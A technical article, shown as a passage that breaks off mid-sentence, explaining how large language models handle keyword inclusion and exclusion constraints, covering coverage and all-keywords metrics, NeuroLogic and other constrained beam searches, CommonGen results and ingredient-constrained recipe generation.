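# Keyword constraints in large language models: how reliably prompts are obeyed and what constrained decoding shows

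## What a keyword constraint is and how success is counted

A keyword constraint requires a text to include given words (inclusion) or leave them out (exclusion). People place such constraints on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. For example, a cook may want a recipe that uses the garlic and steak already in the kitchen, and a language teacher may want a story that uses this week's vocabulary. Researchers like these constraints because a program can check them. Checking whether a text contains the word "frisbee" takes little judgement, unlike deciding whether the text is persuasive.

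*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) reported that models trained on many examples still did not follow keyword constraints reliably, and that a different procedure for choosing the output words enforced them. Models have improved greatly since then, and most users now just list the keywords in their prompt. Whether that is enough depends partly on how a model produces text and partly on what counts as success.

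### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain the usual way of making tokens, byte-pair encoding, with the string "abcababc". The procedure replaces the most frequent pair, "ab", with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". It then replaces "dc", now the most frequent pair, with e, which gives "ede". On a large body of English text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. The most common words become single tokens and rarer words take several, so a keyword may be one token or a short sequence of them.

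Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding procedure uses them to produce text. Suppose a model has written "a man throws a" and gives "ball" a probability of 0.5 and "frisbee" 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it writes "ball". Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the few that score best overall, so a version with "frisbee" can be kept and later end up with the best score. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it would write "frisbee" four times in ten on average.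 A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used for sampling. Near zero it reproduces greedy decoding, at one it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and at high values it approaches a uniformly random choice from the vocabulary.

None of these procedures checks whether "frisbee" is on the user's list. The list affects the text only to the extent that it has already shifted the probabilities. Because generation runs from left to right, a model that has just written "ball" where "frisbee" could have gone must use "frisbee" later or leave it out.

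### Four ways to impose a list

One way to get a model to use given keywords is to fine-tune it on examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a model already trained on general text, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a smaller set of texts for one task. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *CommonGen*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on lines made of a few keywords, an equals sign and a sentence using those keywords. They then gave it new keywords followed by an equals sign and let it complete the line. No explicit rule requires every keyword to appear, so the model has to learn this from the examples, along with their style and typical length.

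The second way is to ask for the words in the prompt. This works as well as it does because of instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many kinds of requests paired with good responses. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) describes two stages for Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The model is first trained on instruction data, then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which reward models score the outputs and training favours high scores. A user can write "use these words" and add a couple of worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Prompting alone means that the constraint is in the input, the model generates text as usual, and nothing checks or enforces the constraint.

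The third way is constrained decoding, in which the procedure that picks the tokens uses the list to choose, exclude or reweight them. Excluding a one-token word is easy, because the procedure can set that token's probability to zero at every step. Including a word is harder, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of these methods. Raising the probability of "frisbee" at every step would make the word appear too often, when it has to appear once, at a point where it fits the sentence. Most methods therefore search among many partial texts for likely ones that also include more of the listed words. Lu and colleagues' procedure is a beam search of this kind.

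Finally, a user can have a program check the finished text for the keywords, discard it if any is missing, and try again. With sampling, this is a form of rejection sampling, and the texts that pass follow the model's conditional distribution, which is its original distribution restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint and rescaled. Retrying is pointless with greedy decoding, since the same prompt should give the same text again. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the user needs 1/p attempts on average, which is a little over two at p = 0.45 and a hundred at p = 0.01. A related method, best-of-N, generates a fixed number of texts and keeps the one with the highest score, which here could be the number of keywords found.

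The four ways differ in the access they need and in what they promise.

| Method | Access needed | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider that runs the training; example texts | Keywords become more likely |
| Prompting alone | Text in, text out | Nothing beyond the model's own reliability |
| Constrained decoding | Token probabilities at each step and control over the choice | Firm exclusion; for inclusion, it depends on the method and on how well the search goes |
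| Checking and retrying | Text in, text out | Every accepted text complies, but one may never arrive |

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has all of this access. Customers of a commercial service have less, and the amount varies by model. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that adds a bias of between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens, where the extremes effectively ban a token or make it the only one selected. It also describes an option to see the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the probability and temperature settings whenever a model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest models, does not allow reasoning to be switched off. Microsoft also listed the token bias as unsupported on the OpenAI reasoning models it offered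 in 2025. OpenAI does enforce output that matches a schema supplied by the developer, but fixing the layout of a record is a different task from working twenty given words into a paragraph. For free prose from a model like Astra, customers therefore have to rely mainly on prompting and retrying.

### Coverage and the all-keywords rate

Suppose a test has N outputs. Output i had to contain $k_i$ keywords, and a scoring program finds $m_i$ of them. Two measures do most of the work in this field. Coverage is the average share of required keywords that appear:

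$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k_i}$$

The all-keywords rate is the share of outputs with nothing missing:

$$\text{all-keywords rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_i = k_i]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the program finds every keyword and 0 otherwise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) use both measures in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, calling them keyword coverage rate and instance success rate.

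Neither formula defines what "finds" means. Take the keywords dog, frisbee, catch and throw, an example from CommonGen, and the sentence "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". A program that looks for exact whole words finds only "dog" and "frisbee", because the sentence has "catches" and "throws" instead of "catch" and "throw". Coverage is 50%, and the sentence fails the all-keywords test. A program that accepts inflected forms finds all four keywords, so the same sentence scores 100% and passes. Lin and colleagues allow inflections in CommonGen, so the second result is correct for that task.

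Papers differ in how they accept inflected forms of a keyword. Lin and colleagues reduce the words of the output to their dictionary forms, or lemmas, before comparing them with the list. A good lemmatiser turns "caught" into "catch". Lu and colleagues list the permitted forms of each keyword and require at least one of them, so either "food" or "foods" satisfies the keyword "food". *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) uses a stemmer, which strips endings by rule. This matches "catches" to "catch" but will generally miss "caught". Searching for a keyword's letters anywhere in the text would be cruder still, since it would find "cat" in "catches".

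Tools of this kind make mistakes. One system in Lorandi and Belz's comparison included every keyword according to exact matching but scored 98.9% on one of the lemma-based measures, which they attribute to the lemmatiser. Matching can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues describe a model that had to use "courthouse" and produced a sentence about a basketball court beside a player's house. A matcher that accepted word parts would have passed it.

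### How far the two measures part

High coverage can go with a mediocre all-keywords rate. Suppose each of four keywords appears with probability 0.82, independently of the others. Coverage is then 82%, but all four appear together with probability

$$0.82^4 \approx 0.45$$

so more than half the texts lack something. The gap widens with the length of the list. With twenty keywords at 95% each, the same calculation gives about 36%.

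The independence assumption is only for illustration. Real omissions may not be independent, so the all-keywords rate cannot be calculated from coverage alone. With four keywords and 82% coverage, it could be anywhere from 28% to 82%. It is 28% if each defective text lacks just one keyword, and 82% if 18% of the texts contain none of the keywords and the rest contain all of them.

Lorandi and Belz's results for Llama 2 suggest that the keywords a model includes tend to cluster in the same texts. They gave the 70-billion-parameter chat model lists of four words, such as "router, Linux, keyboard, server", with no worked examples in the prompt. By exact matching, at least one keyword appeared in 89.8% of the texts and all four in 27.6%. Coverage by lemma matching was 57.9% or 60.2%, depending on the tool. If each keyword appeared independently 58% of the time, all four would appear together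 in only about 11% of texts. The observed rate was more than twice that, even though exact matching is stricter than lemma matching. Part of the reason may be that some lists were easier than others. Llama 2 is an old model and its scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the spread shows how much results depend on the choice of measure. The study's headline figure for this model, 58.9%, is the average of the two exact-match rates and the two coverage figures, so it is neither a coverage rate nor an all-keywords rate.

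Which measure matters more depends on the use. If an editor will revise the draft, missing words can be added in seconds, and coverage is a rough measure of the work left. If the text will be sent out without review and must include terms required by a contract or a safety notice, one omission makes the whole output unusable, so the all-keywords rate matters more.

### Extra items, and sense

Some constraints also forbid adding anything of the same kind, as when a recipe must use the given ingredients and no others. The frisbee task has no such rule, so "man" is not an error there; the task only requires four words to be present. When additions are forbidden, omissions are easier to count than extra items, because the program already has the list of required keywords. To detect extra items, it also needs a list of everything that would count as extra. For a recipe, that means a catalogue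 of ingredients, so that the program can flag "pork" if the cook did not supply it without also flagging "pan".

For recipes, Lu and colleagues count as extra any ingredient in a catalogue of known ingredients that was not among those given. This count misses ingredients that the catalogue lacks, and it can wrongly include words with two meanings, such as "date" or "stock". It also depends on whether "vegetables" is treated as a new ingredient or as a name for the onions already on the list. Lu and colleagues let a generic term stand for a given ingredient. A reported rate of extra items therefore deserves more suspicion than a reported rate of omissions.

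Coverage scores don't measure whether the text makes sense. The string "dog frisbee catch throw" has full coverage under every rule above, and so does a sentence in which the dog throws the frisbee and the man catches it. Longer texts can also score higher because they have more room for the keywords. To offset this, *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance* (2021) penalizes sentences with more than twice as many words as there are keywords.

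One model tested by Lin and colleagues, which had the keywords built into its generation procedure, reached 94.5% coverage, compared with 79.1% for fine-tuned GPT-2. But it tended to string the words together into nonsense, and when people ranked the outputs of six systems for plausibility, it came first about 3% of the time, compared with 21.5% for GPT-2. Because a method that forces words into a text can look better than it is when only keywords are counted, researchers usually report some measure of quality as well. *SRS-Stories* (2025), a study of stories for language learners, uses a program to count the vocabulary words and a second language model to grade grammar, coherence and interest from 1 to 5. These grades are weaker evidence than a word count because they depend on the grading model's judgement.

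## Fine-tuned models on CommonGen and the NeuroLogic result of 2020

Much of the early evidence about keyword constraints comes from CommonGen. Each item in the dataset gives three to five everyday nouns and verbs, and the model has to use them all in a sentence that describes a plausible scene. Lin and colleagues built the dataset to test common sense rather than obedience. The task requires everyday knowledge, such as that people throw frisbees and dogs catch them, and the ability to combine words that did not appear together in training. One test item is "pear, basket, pick, put, tree". The word "pear" never appears in the training data, but anyone who knows how people pick apples can write the sentence.

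CommonGen has 35,141 keyword sets and 77,449 sentences. The training sentences are image and video captions, while crowd workers wrote new sentences for the test items. The test is harder than the training data because no two keywords from a test item occur together in any training item, and because all 1,497 test items have four or five keywords, while about 77% of the training items have three. A model may therefore omit a word because the combination is unfamiliar or the list is longer, even if it has learned to use every keyword. Sentences written by people still cover 99.3% of the keywords.

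### Why fine-tuning might leave words out

To explain why fine-tuned models still left out keywords, Lu and colleagues pointed to the training objective. Fine-tuning reduces this quantity over the training sentences:

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the human sentence, and no term in it counts keywords. A model can reduce the loss by using the given words, but also by learning that captions are short, use the present tense and often begin with "a man". Lu and colleagues call this under-specification, because a model with a lower loss will not necessarily include more of the given words.

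The argument has a limit, because every training sentence contains all its keywords, so a model that matched the training data perfectly would never omit one. The training objective does encourage the model to include every keyword, but it gives an omission no more weight than any other equally improbable choice of words.

*Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance* tested the effect of rewarding coverage directly in training. The researchers first fine-tuned UniLM, a pretrained text model, in the usual way and then used reinforcement learning on whole sentences that it generated. With coverage as the only reward and ordinary beam search, coverage rose from 88.7% to 91.5%. A decoding procedure that favoured keywords raised it more, to 94.4% without the reward and 96.3% with it. However, the reinforcement learning was gentle, with a learning rate a thousandth of that used in fine-tuning.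 In another run, which also rewarded fluency and used the keyword lists of the test items, coverage reached 98.5% with ordinary beam search. The model can apparently learn the rule, at least for lists it has practised on, which supports the idea that the usual training objective was part of the problem.

### How NeuroLogic works

NeuroLogic leaves the weights alone and changes the search. It takes constraints as an AND of ORs, which logicians call conjunctive normal form. For the keywords "dog" and "catch", the constraint is

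$$(\text{dog} \lor \text{dogs}) \land (\text{catch} \lor \text{catches} \lor \text{caught} \lor \text{catching})$$

Each bracket is a clause, and the text must satisfy every clause. A clause can also forbid a word, and Lu and colleagues used this to keep unlisted ingredients out of recipes. In a translation test, they required the German or French word for a person's occupation to appear in the correct grammatical gender and banned the other form. This raised gender accuracy in German from 60.5% to 91.0%.

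Ideally, the procedure would find the most probable text that satisfies all L clauses. Lu and colleagues replace this strict requirement with a penalty:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; P(y \mid x) - \lambda' \sum_{i=1}^{L} (1 - C_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the text satisfies clause i and 0 otherwise, and λ′ is large. Checking every possible text is infeasible, so NeuroLogic uses a modified beam search. For each partial text, it tracks which of four states each clause is in.

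| State of the clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfied, but the text can still satisfy it | "dog" is required and has not appeared |
| Unsatisfied for good | "pork" is forbidden and has appeared |
| Satisfied, but the text can still break it | "pork" is forbidden and has not appeared |
| Satisfied for good | "dog" is required and has appeared |

CommonGen only requires words, so there a clause starts out unsatisfied and becomes satisfied for good when any permitted form appears.

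At each step, the procedure extends every text in the beam with every token in the vocabulary. It then chooses k of the resulting candidates in three stages.

1. **Pruning.** It discards candidates that have broken a clause for good. From the rest, it keeps those that rank high enough both in probability and in the number of satisfied clauses.
2. **Grouping.** It puts candidates together if they have satisfied exactly the same clauses for good. A text with "dog" and a text with "frisbee" go into different groups, although each has one keyword.
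3. **Selecting.** It ranks the candidates within each group by a score, then takes the best from each group in turn until it has k of them.

The score combines probability with a bonus for being partway through a keyword. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A★esque Decoding*, a follow-up to the original work, write it as

$$s = \log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda \max_{a} \frac{|\hat{a}|}{|a|}$$

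where a is a missing keyword or phrase, |a| is its length, and |â| is the length of the part that the text has just produced. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text so far is "The boy climbs an apple", the fraction is one half. Without the bonus, the search could drop a rare phrase after its first, improbable token. When the search ends, NeuroLogic returns the highest-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses. It can therefore return a text with a keyword missing if the beam contains nothing better.

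### Three steps with two keywords

Suppose the keywords are "dog" and "frisbee", the beam has two places, and λ is 3. GPT-2 splits "frisbee" into the tokens "fr", "is" and "bee", so each token adds 1 to the bonus. The beam holds "A man throws a", with a log-probability of −2.00, and "A dog chases a", with −3.00. A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more probable. The main candidates, with made-up probabilities for the next token, are as follows.

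| Candidate | Keywords so far | Log-probability | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man throws a ball | none | −2.69 | 0 | −2.69 |
| A man throws a stick | none | −3.20 | 0 | −3.20 |
| A man throws a fr | none | −4.30 | 1 | −3.30 |
| A dog chases a ball | dog | −3.92 | 0 | −3.92 |
| A dog chases a cat | dog | −4.20 | 0 | −4.20 |
| A dog chases a fr | dog | −4.61 | 1 | −3.61 |

Ordinary beam search keeps the two most probable texts, one about a man throwing a ball and one about a man throwing a stick. It drops every candidate that mentions a dog or has started the word "frisbee". NeuroLogic, with pruning limits loose enough to keep all six candidates, takes the best one from each group, so its beam holds "A man throws a ball" and "A dog chases a fr".

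At the second step, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 after "fr", so the log-probability of the dog sentence falls only slightly, to −4.71. Its bonus rises to 2. The other place goes to "A man throws a ball to", at −3.39, because it is the best text with no keywords.

At the third step, "bee" completes "frisbee". "A dog chases a frisbee" now has both keywords and is in a group of its own, with a log-probability of −4.72 and no further bonus available. "A man throws a ball to his" is more probable at −4.30 but has no keywords yet. Both stay in the beam. If the search ended with these two, NeuroLogic would return the dog sentence.

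### Older decoders and their running time

Constrained decoding predates NeuroLogic. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, wanted image captions to name objects that another program had recognised. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, wanted translators to be able to correct a phrase and have the system build a new translation around it. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, introduced a faster method. These methods differ mainly in which partial texts they compare with each other, which also determines how much computation they need. In the table, N is the length of the text, k the beam size and C the number of constraints.

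| Method | Texts compete if they have | Beam places for 5 one-token keywords, k = 10 | Growth in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search | the same keywords | 320 | $N k 2^C$ |
| Grid beam search | the same number of keyword tokens | 60 | $N k C$ |
| Dynamic beam allocation | the same number of keyword tokens | 10 | $N k$ |
| NeuroLogic | the same keywords | 10 | $N k$ |

Constrained beam search keeps a full beam for every subset of the keywords, so five keywords need 32 beams. Grid beam search needs only six, one for each number of keywords a text can contain, from zero to five. Dynamic beam allocation divides a single beam among those six groups. NeuroLogic also uses a single beam but groups texts by the exact keywords they contain, as constrained beam search does. A beam with ten places can't hold texts from all 32 groups, so NeuroLogic may still lose a promising combination.

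The formulas give the number of calls to the language model, usually the part that takes the most computation, and leave out constant factors. Post and Vilar's method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence regardless of the number of constraints, about three times as long as decoding without constraints. A small beam also lowered translation quality. With a beam of five and four random words to place, their translations scored worse than unconstrained ones.

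A search that counts keywords without tracking which ones have appeared tends to leave rare words until the end, where they may no longer fit. A text that has used the common word "man" is usually ranked above one that has used the rare word "javelin", because it is more probable. Lu and colleagues pointed this out in 2020, and Papay and Klinger (2026) measured it in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. They had a small model write 1,000 sentences, each with five random words. Under grid beam search, common words tended to come earlier, with a weak but clear correlation of −0.10 between a word's frequency and its position. Constrained beam search showed no significant correlation and found more probable sentences, but it took 47 seconds per sentence, compared with 21 for grid beam search.

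On CommonGen, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation under grid beam search was −0.28. Papay and Klinger's remedy subtracts an estimate of how improbable the remaining keywords are, so a text gets credit for including a hard word early. This weakened the correlation to −0.06, made the typical sentence more than 2.7 times as probable, and took almost no extra time. They left the keywords out of the prompt, so these figures reflect only the effect of the search.

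### Coverage before and after

Lu and colleagues applied NeuroLogic to six fine-tuned models and to GPT-2 without fine-tuning, and coverage rose for every model. Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned the same kinds of models, and their results with ordinary beam search are a useful check. All figures are percentages on the test items.

| Model | Beam search, Lin and colleagues | Beam search, Lu and colleagues | NeuroLogic |
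|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 97.7 |
| BERT-Gen | 86.1 | 89.2 | 97.3 |
| UniLM | 89.2 | 90.5 | 97.8 |
| UniLM-v2 | 89.1 | 92.8 | 97.9 |
| T5-Large | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.5 |
| BART | 97.4 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | not tested | 8.3 | 96.0 |

The jump from 8.3% to 96.0% is not very surprising, because GPT-2 without fine-tuning had learned to continue text, not to treat a list of words as a request. With ordinary decoding, it wrote text unrelated to the list. NeuroLogic both specified the required words and enforced their use during decoding.

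NeuroLogic's gain for BART is small, at 3.7 percentage points over Lu and colleagues' own baseline and only 1.3 over Lin and colleagues' baseline. For T5-Large, the two baselines differ by more than five points. Fine-tuning details evidently matter, and part of NeuroLogic's gain for T5-Large may have come from compensating for a weak training run.

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), which proposes a rival method guided by a hidden Markov model, reproduced NeuroLogic on fine-tuned GPT-2 and found that 93.9% of sentences contained all the required keywords. About one sentence in sixteen lacked at least one.

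### Text quality

The older decoders already reached about 97% coverage with fine-tuned GPT-2, so NeuroLogic's advantage over them is in the quality of the sentences. The next table includes two automatic measures, BLEU-4 and SPICE. BLEU-4 counts the word sequences, up to four words long, that a sentence shares with human-written ones. SPICE compares the objects and relations they describe, and in Lin and colleagues' tests it matched people's rankings of the models most closely. The last column gives crowd workers' average overall rating for 100 items, on a three-point scale. The beam search row comes from Lu and colleagues' 2020 paper, and the other rows come from the follow-up.

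| Decoding of fine-tuned GPT-2 | Coverage (%) | BLEU-4 | SPICE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 82.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 | not rated |
| Constrained beam search | 97.6 | 20.6 | 27.1 | 2.23 |
| Grid beam search | 97.4 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5 | 18.7 | 26.3 | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 97.6 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 2.60 |

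All three older methods scored below plain beam search on BLEU-4, and none beat it on SPICE. For the words "ball, dog, mouth, run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape." NeuroLogic produced "A dog is running and chewing on a ball in its mouth."

NeuroLogic's lead over plain beam search is harder to interpret than its lead over the older decoders. The human-written sentences contain all the keywords, so adding a missing keyword tends to raise both automatic scores even if the writing is no better. This can't explain the older decoders' lower scores, because they included just as many keywords as NeuroLogic. The tendency to use easy words first can't fully explain those scores either, because constrained beam search doesn't do this and still scored lower than NeuroLogic.

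Results for the older methods also vary between studies. When Lin and colleagues used dynamic beam allocation with BART, coverage fell from 97.4% to 84.8%, so a constrained decoder does not always improve results. The drop is odd because the method does not let a sentence end until it has met every constraint. A limit on sentence length or some other detail of the set-up may have been responsible.

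### Looking a few words ahead

NeuroLogic scores a partial text by what it already contains, and the follow-up by Lu, Welleck and colleagues adds an estimate of what is likely to come. In their example, the text still needs the word "snow", and the next word could be "summer" or "winter". The model assigns a slightly higher probability to "summer", but the procedure selects "winter" because it makes "snow" much more likely a few words later.

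The procedure makes the estimate by having the model continue each candidate for several tokens and measuring how probable a missing keyword becomes along the way. It multiplies the logarithm of that probability by a weight and adds the result to the score. Looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best. Looking further ahead gave worse results, probably because guesses about distant words are poor.

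Coverage on fine-tuned GPT-2 was already high and hardly changed. The all-keywords rate improved more. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* reports it as 97.9%, compared with 93.9% without lookahead. The paper also lists coverage as 97.8%, but coverage can't be lower than the all-keywords rate on the same texts, so the two figures must come from different runs. Text quality improved more without fine-tuning, with BLEU-4 rising from 24.7 to 28.6 and the human rating from 2.50 to 2.70.

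Lookahead can be very slow. On one A100 graphics processor, *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* measured 8.5 to 11.4 seconds per sentence with the fine-tuned model, depending on the number of keywords. With a GPT-2 trained on CommonGen's sentences but not its keyword lists, the same method took 473 to 614 seconds. Fine-tuning on the lists complements lookahead because it makes the model more likely to produce the right words, which shortens the search.

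### More data and larger models

Lu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and the size of GPT-2. With ordinary beam search, ten times as much data improved coverage only modestly. Even when fine-tuned on all the data, GPT-2 covered 82.2% of the keywords, while NeuroLogic achieved 96.0% with no fine-tuning.

NeuroLogic helped at every model size. With it, small models without fine-tuning often beat considerably larger fine-tuned ones that used beam search, in both text quality and coverage. Lu and colleagues wrote that their results suggest "the limit of large-scale neural networks" for precise control of text.

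This conclusion goes too far. The size comparison covers only GPT-2 models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues' results for T5 differ sharply. With the same data and objective, the base version covered 76.7% of the keywords and the large version 95.3%. BART did better still, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because its pretraining task, restoring damaged text, prepares it to turn fragments into sentences. If the usual objective set a firm limit, two models trained with it should not differ by 18 points, as GPT-2 and BART do.

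The comparison is also uneven. The fine-tuned models had to infer the rule from examples, while Lu and colleagues gave it to NeuroLogic explicitly, and the coverage score checks almost the same rule. High coverage therefore shows that the search works but is weak evidence about what a network can learn. The quality ratings are better evidence that the method is useful.

Later work reached high coverage by changing the training or the model. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mention Flags (MF)*, built a model that tracks which keywords it has already used. They report that it satisfied more constraints than constrained decoders on CommonGen, produced better text and ran much faster. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Unified Controllable Text Generation via Regular Expression Instruction*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, which then covered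 100% of the keywords on CommonGen's development items.

To get that perfect score, Zheng and colleagues gave the model each keyword in the exact form and order in which a human-written sentence used it. If the first output failed a check, their program drew up to 512 more. They also tested GPT-3.5 with a plain request and eight worked examples. It reached 98.9% coverage without fine-tuning, though again with the order and word forms supplied and up to eight retries. These results make a fixed limit of neural networks implausible, but they don't show that a single prompt is enough. None of Lu and colleagues' CommonGen models was instruction-tuned, so their experiment doesn't measure how well a chat model follows a list in its prompt.

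The 2020 result does establish the narrower point that a fine-tuned model can be capable of a good sentence with all the required words even when beam search doesn't find it. NeuroLogic changes no weights, so its sentences come from the same probabilities that ordinary beam search used. A model assigns some probability to almost any string, so finding a sentence with all the required words proves little by itself, but people found these sentences reasonably good. For the words "throw, knife, stand, target, front", fine-tuned GPT-2 with beam search wrote "A man is holding a knife and standing in front of a target." With NeuroLogic, it wrote "A man stands and throws a knife in front of a target."

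Beam search could have missed the sentence with "throw" for either of two reasons. It may have dropped the beginning of that sentence too early, in which case a wider beam could help. Or the model may have given the sentence without "throw" a higher probability, and then even a perfect search for the most probable text would have left the word out. In that case, either the search has to take the keyword list into account, or the model has to learn to give a higher probability to sentences that contain all the keywords.

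## Recipes that must use every ingredient and add none

CommonGen lets a model add any words as long as the given ones appear. A recipe for someone with a fixed set of ingredients is stricter, because it can fail by adding an ingredient as well as by leaving one out. Lu and colleagues also tested NeuroLogic on this task. They used RecipeGPT, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Recipe1M+, a collection of over a million recipes. The model writes cooking instructions from the name of a dish and a list of ingredients. The average recipe has nine ingredients and 118 words, about nine times the length of a CommonGen sentence.

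### The two-part constraint

Let E be the set of given ingredients and G a catalogue of all known ingredients. D(e, y) is true if the text y contains the phrase e, and $e^T$ is a generic name for e, such as "vegetables" for "onions". The constraint is

$$\big(\forall e \in E:\; D(e, y) \lor D(e^T, y)\big) \;\land\; \big(\forall e \in G \setminus E:\; \neg D(e, y)\big)$$

The first part of the constraint requires the text to mention every given ingredient, by its own name or its generic one, and the second part forbids mentioning anything else in the catalogue. If the cook has steak and garlic, the text must mention both and must not mention pork, beans or any other catalogue entry.

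Lu and colleagues measured omissions by coverage and additions by a score called Extra. Extra is the number of unlisted ingredients in a recipe divided by the number of given ones, averaged over recipes. The table gives both scores as percentages. BLEU-4 again measures overlap with the human-written text.

| Decoding of RecipeGPT | Coverage | Extra | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (top-p) | 86.4 | 15.4 | 11.7 |
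| Beam search | 86.5 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 89.6 | 1.15 | 8.8 |
| NeuroLogic | 95.8 | 0.6 | 13.8 |

For a typical recipe with nine ingredients, beam search left out about 1.2 of them and added about 1.3 others. NeuroLogic left out about 0.4 and added one extra ingredient for every 18 or 19 recipes, but many of its recipes were still incomplete. Lu and colleagues don't report the share of recipes that contained every ingredient. If omissions were independent, NeuroLogic's 95.8% coverage would mean that about 68% of nine-ingredient recipes were complete, compared with 27% for beam search.

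Lu and colleagues write that NeuroLogic can "guarantee" that no other ingredients appear, but its Extra score of 0.6 means that some did. The search discards any candidate that contains a forbidden phrase, so these extra ingredients may have appeared in forms, such as plurals, that the scoring program recognised but the ban did not cover.

### Water, salt and the closed list

Lu and colleagues use the same ingredient catalogue to ban extra ingredients and to score recipes for them, so an extra ingredient missing from the catalogue would be neither banned nor counted as an error. For example, a recipe could call for an obscure spice that the cook doesn't own and still get a perfect score.

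Overlapping names also cause trouble. If the catalogue lists both "pepper" and "black pepper" and the cook has only black pepper, the formula taken literally requires "black pepper" but forbids the word "pepper" within it. A working program needs a rule to handle this, such as letting a longer permitted name override a shorter forbidden one.

Ingredient lists often leave out staples such as water and salt. Suppose the list is pasta, milk and cheese. A sensible recipe boils the pasta in salted water. If water and salt are both in the catalogue, they count as two extra items against three given ones, for an Extra score of 67%. Lu and colleagues don't discuss water or salt, and they report no Extra score for the human-written recipes. Some of the 14.3% under beam search may therefore be ordinary cooking rather than invention.

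The same gap weakens their explanation of why fine-tuning fails. CommonGen's training sentences obey the rule the model is meant to learn, but human-written recipes may well include unlisted water or refer to "the dry ingredients" without naming them. A model that imitated such recipes perfectly would break the constraint about as often as their writers did.

Unlisted staples would come up constantly in practice. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) had eight language models write about 1.3 million recipes, and 30% of the ingredient lists included an entry for salt. One solution is to state which extras are acceptable. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) does this in a prompt for new dishes made from the ingredients of an existing menu. The prompt allows six more ingredients, including tofu, lentils and eggs, and requires an exact match for everything else,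 so the list is still closed. A cook could use the same approach to allow water, salt and perhaps oil, though someone with an allergy would need to consider very carefully whether to include oil.

### Forbidding a word one token at a time

Dynamic beam allocation, the older decoder in the table, removed 92% of the extra ingredients but only 23% of the omissions. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since it can't accept "onions or vegetables" as alternatives, but a gap like this is to be expected because leaving ingredients out is much easier than making sure every required one appears.

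The reason is that a program can detect a forbidden word at the moment it appears. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. At each step, a checker takes the text so far, tries every token in the vocabulary as the next one, and marks it 1 if the result is still acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If $m_v$ is the mark for token v, the model's probability p(v) becomes

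$$p'(v) = \frac{m_v \, p(v)}{\sum_u m_u \, p(u)}$$

A forbidden token now has probability zero, and its former probability is redistributed among the other tokens. The checker needs only the text the model has already written. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon et al., 2023) explains that when the only constraints are exclusions, even constrained beam search reduces to discarding candidates that introduce a forbidden word.

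The same check does almost nothing for inclusion. If "garlic" is still missing after fifty words, no next word is a mistake, because the garlic can always come later. The checker can reject only the token that ends the text. This keeps the model writing but doesn't steer it towards garlic, so the text may continue until it hits the length limit. Decoders built for CommonGen therefore use search or lookahead.

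Token masking can also damage the text. Take the cook with pasta, milk and cheese again, and suppose that the model starts the recipe with "Bring a large pot of" 60% of the time and with "Cook the pasta" 40% of the time. After "pot of", it gives "water" 98%, "milk" 1% and other unlisted liquids 1%. The mask removes everything except milk, so 60% of the recipes now boil a large pot of milk. In the conditional distribution, which rescales whole texts, that opening would have a share of only

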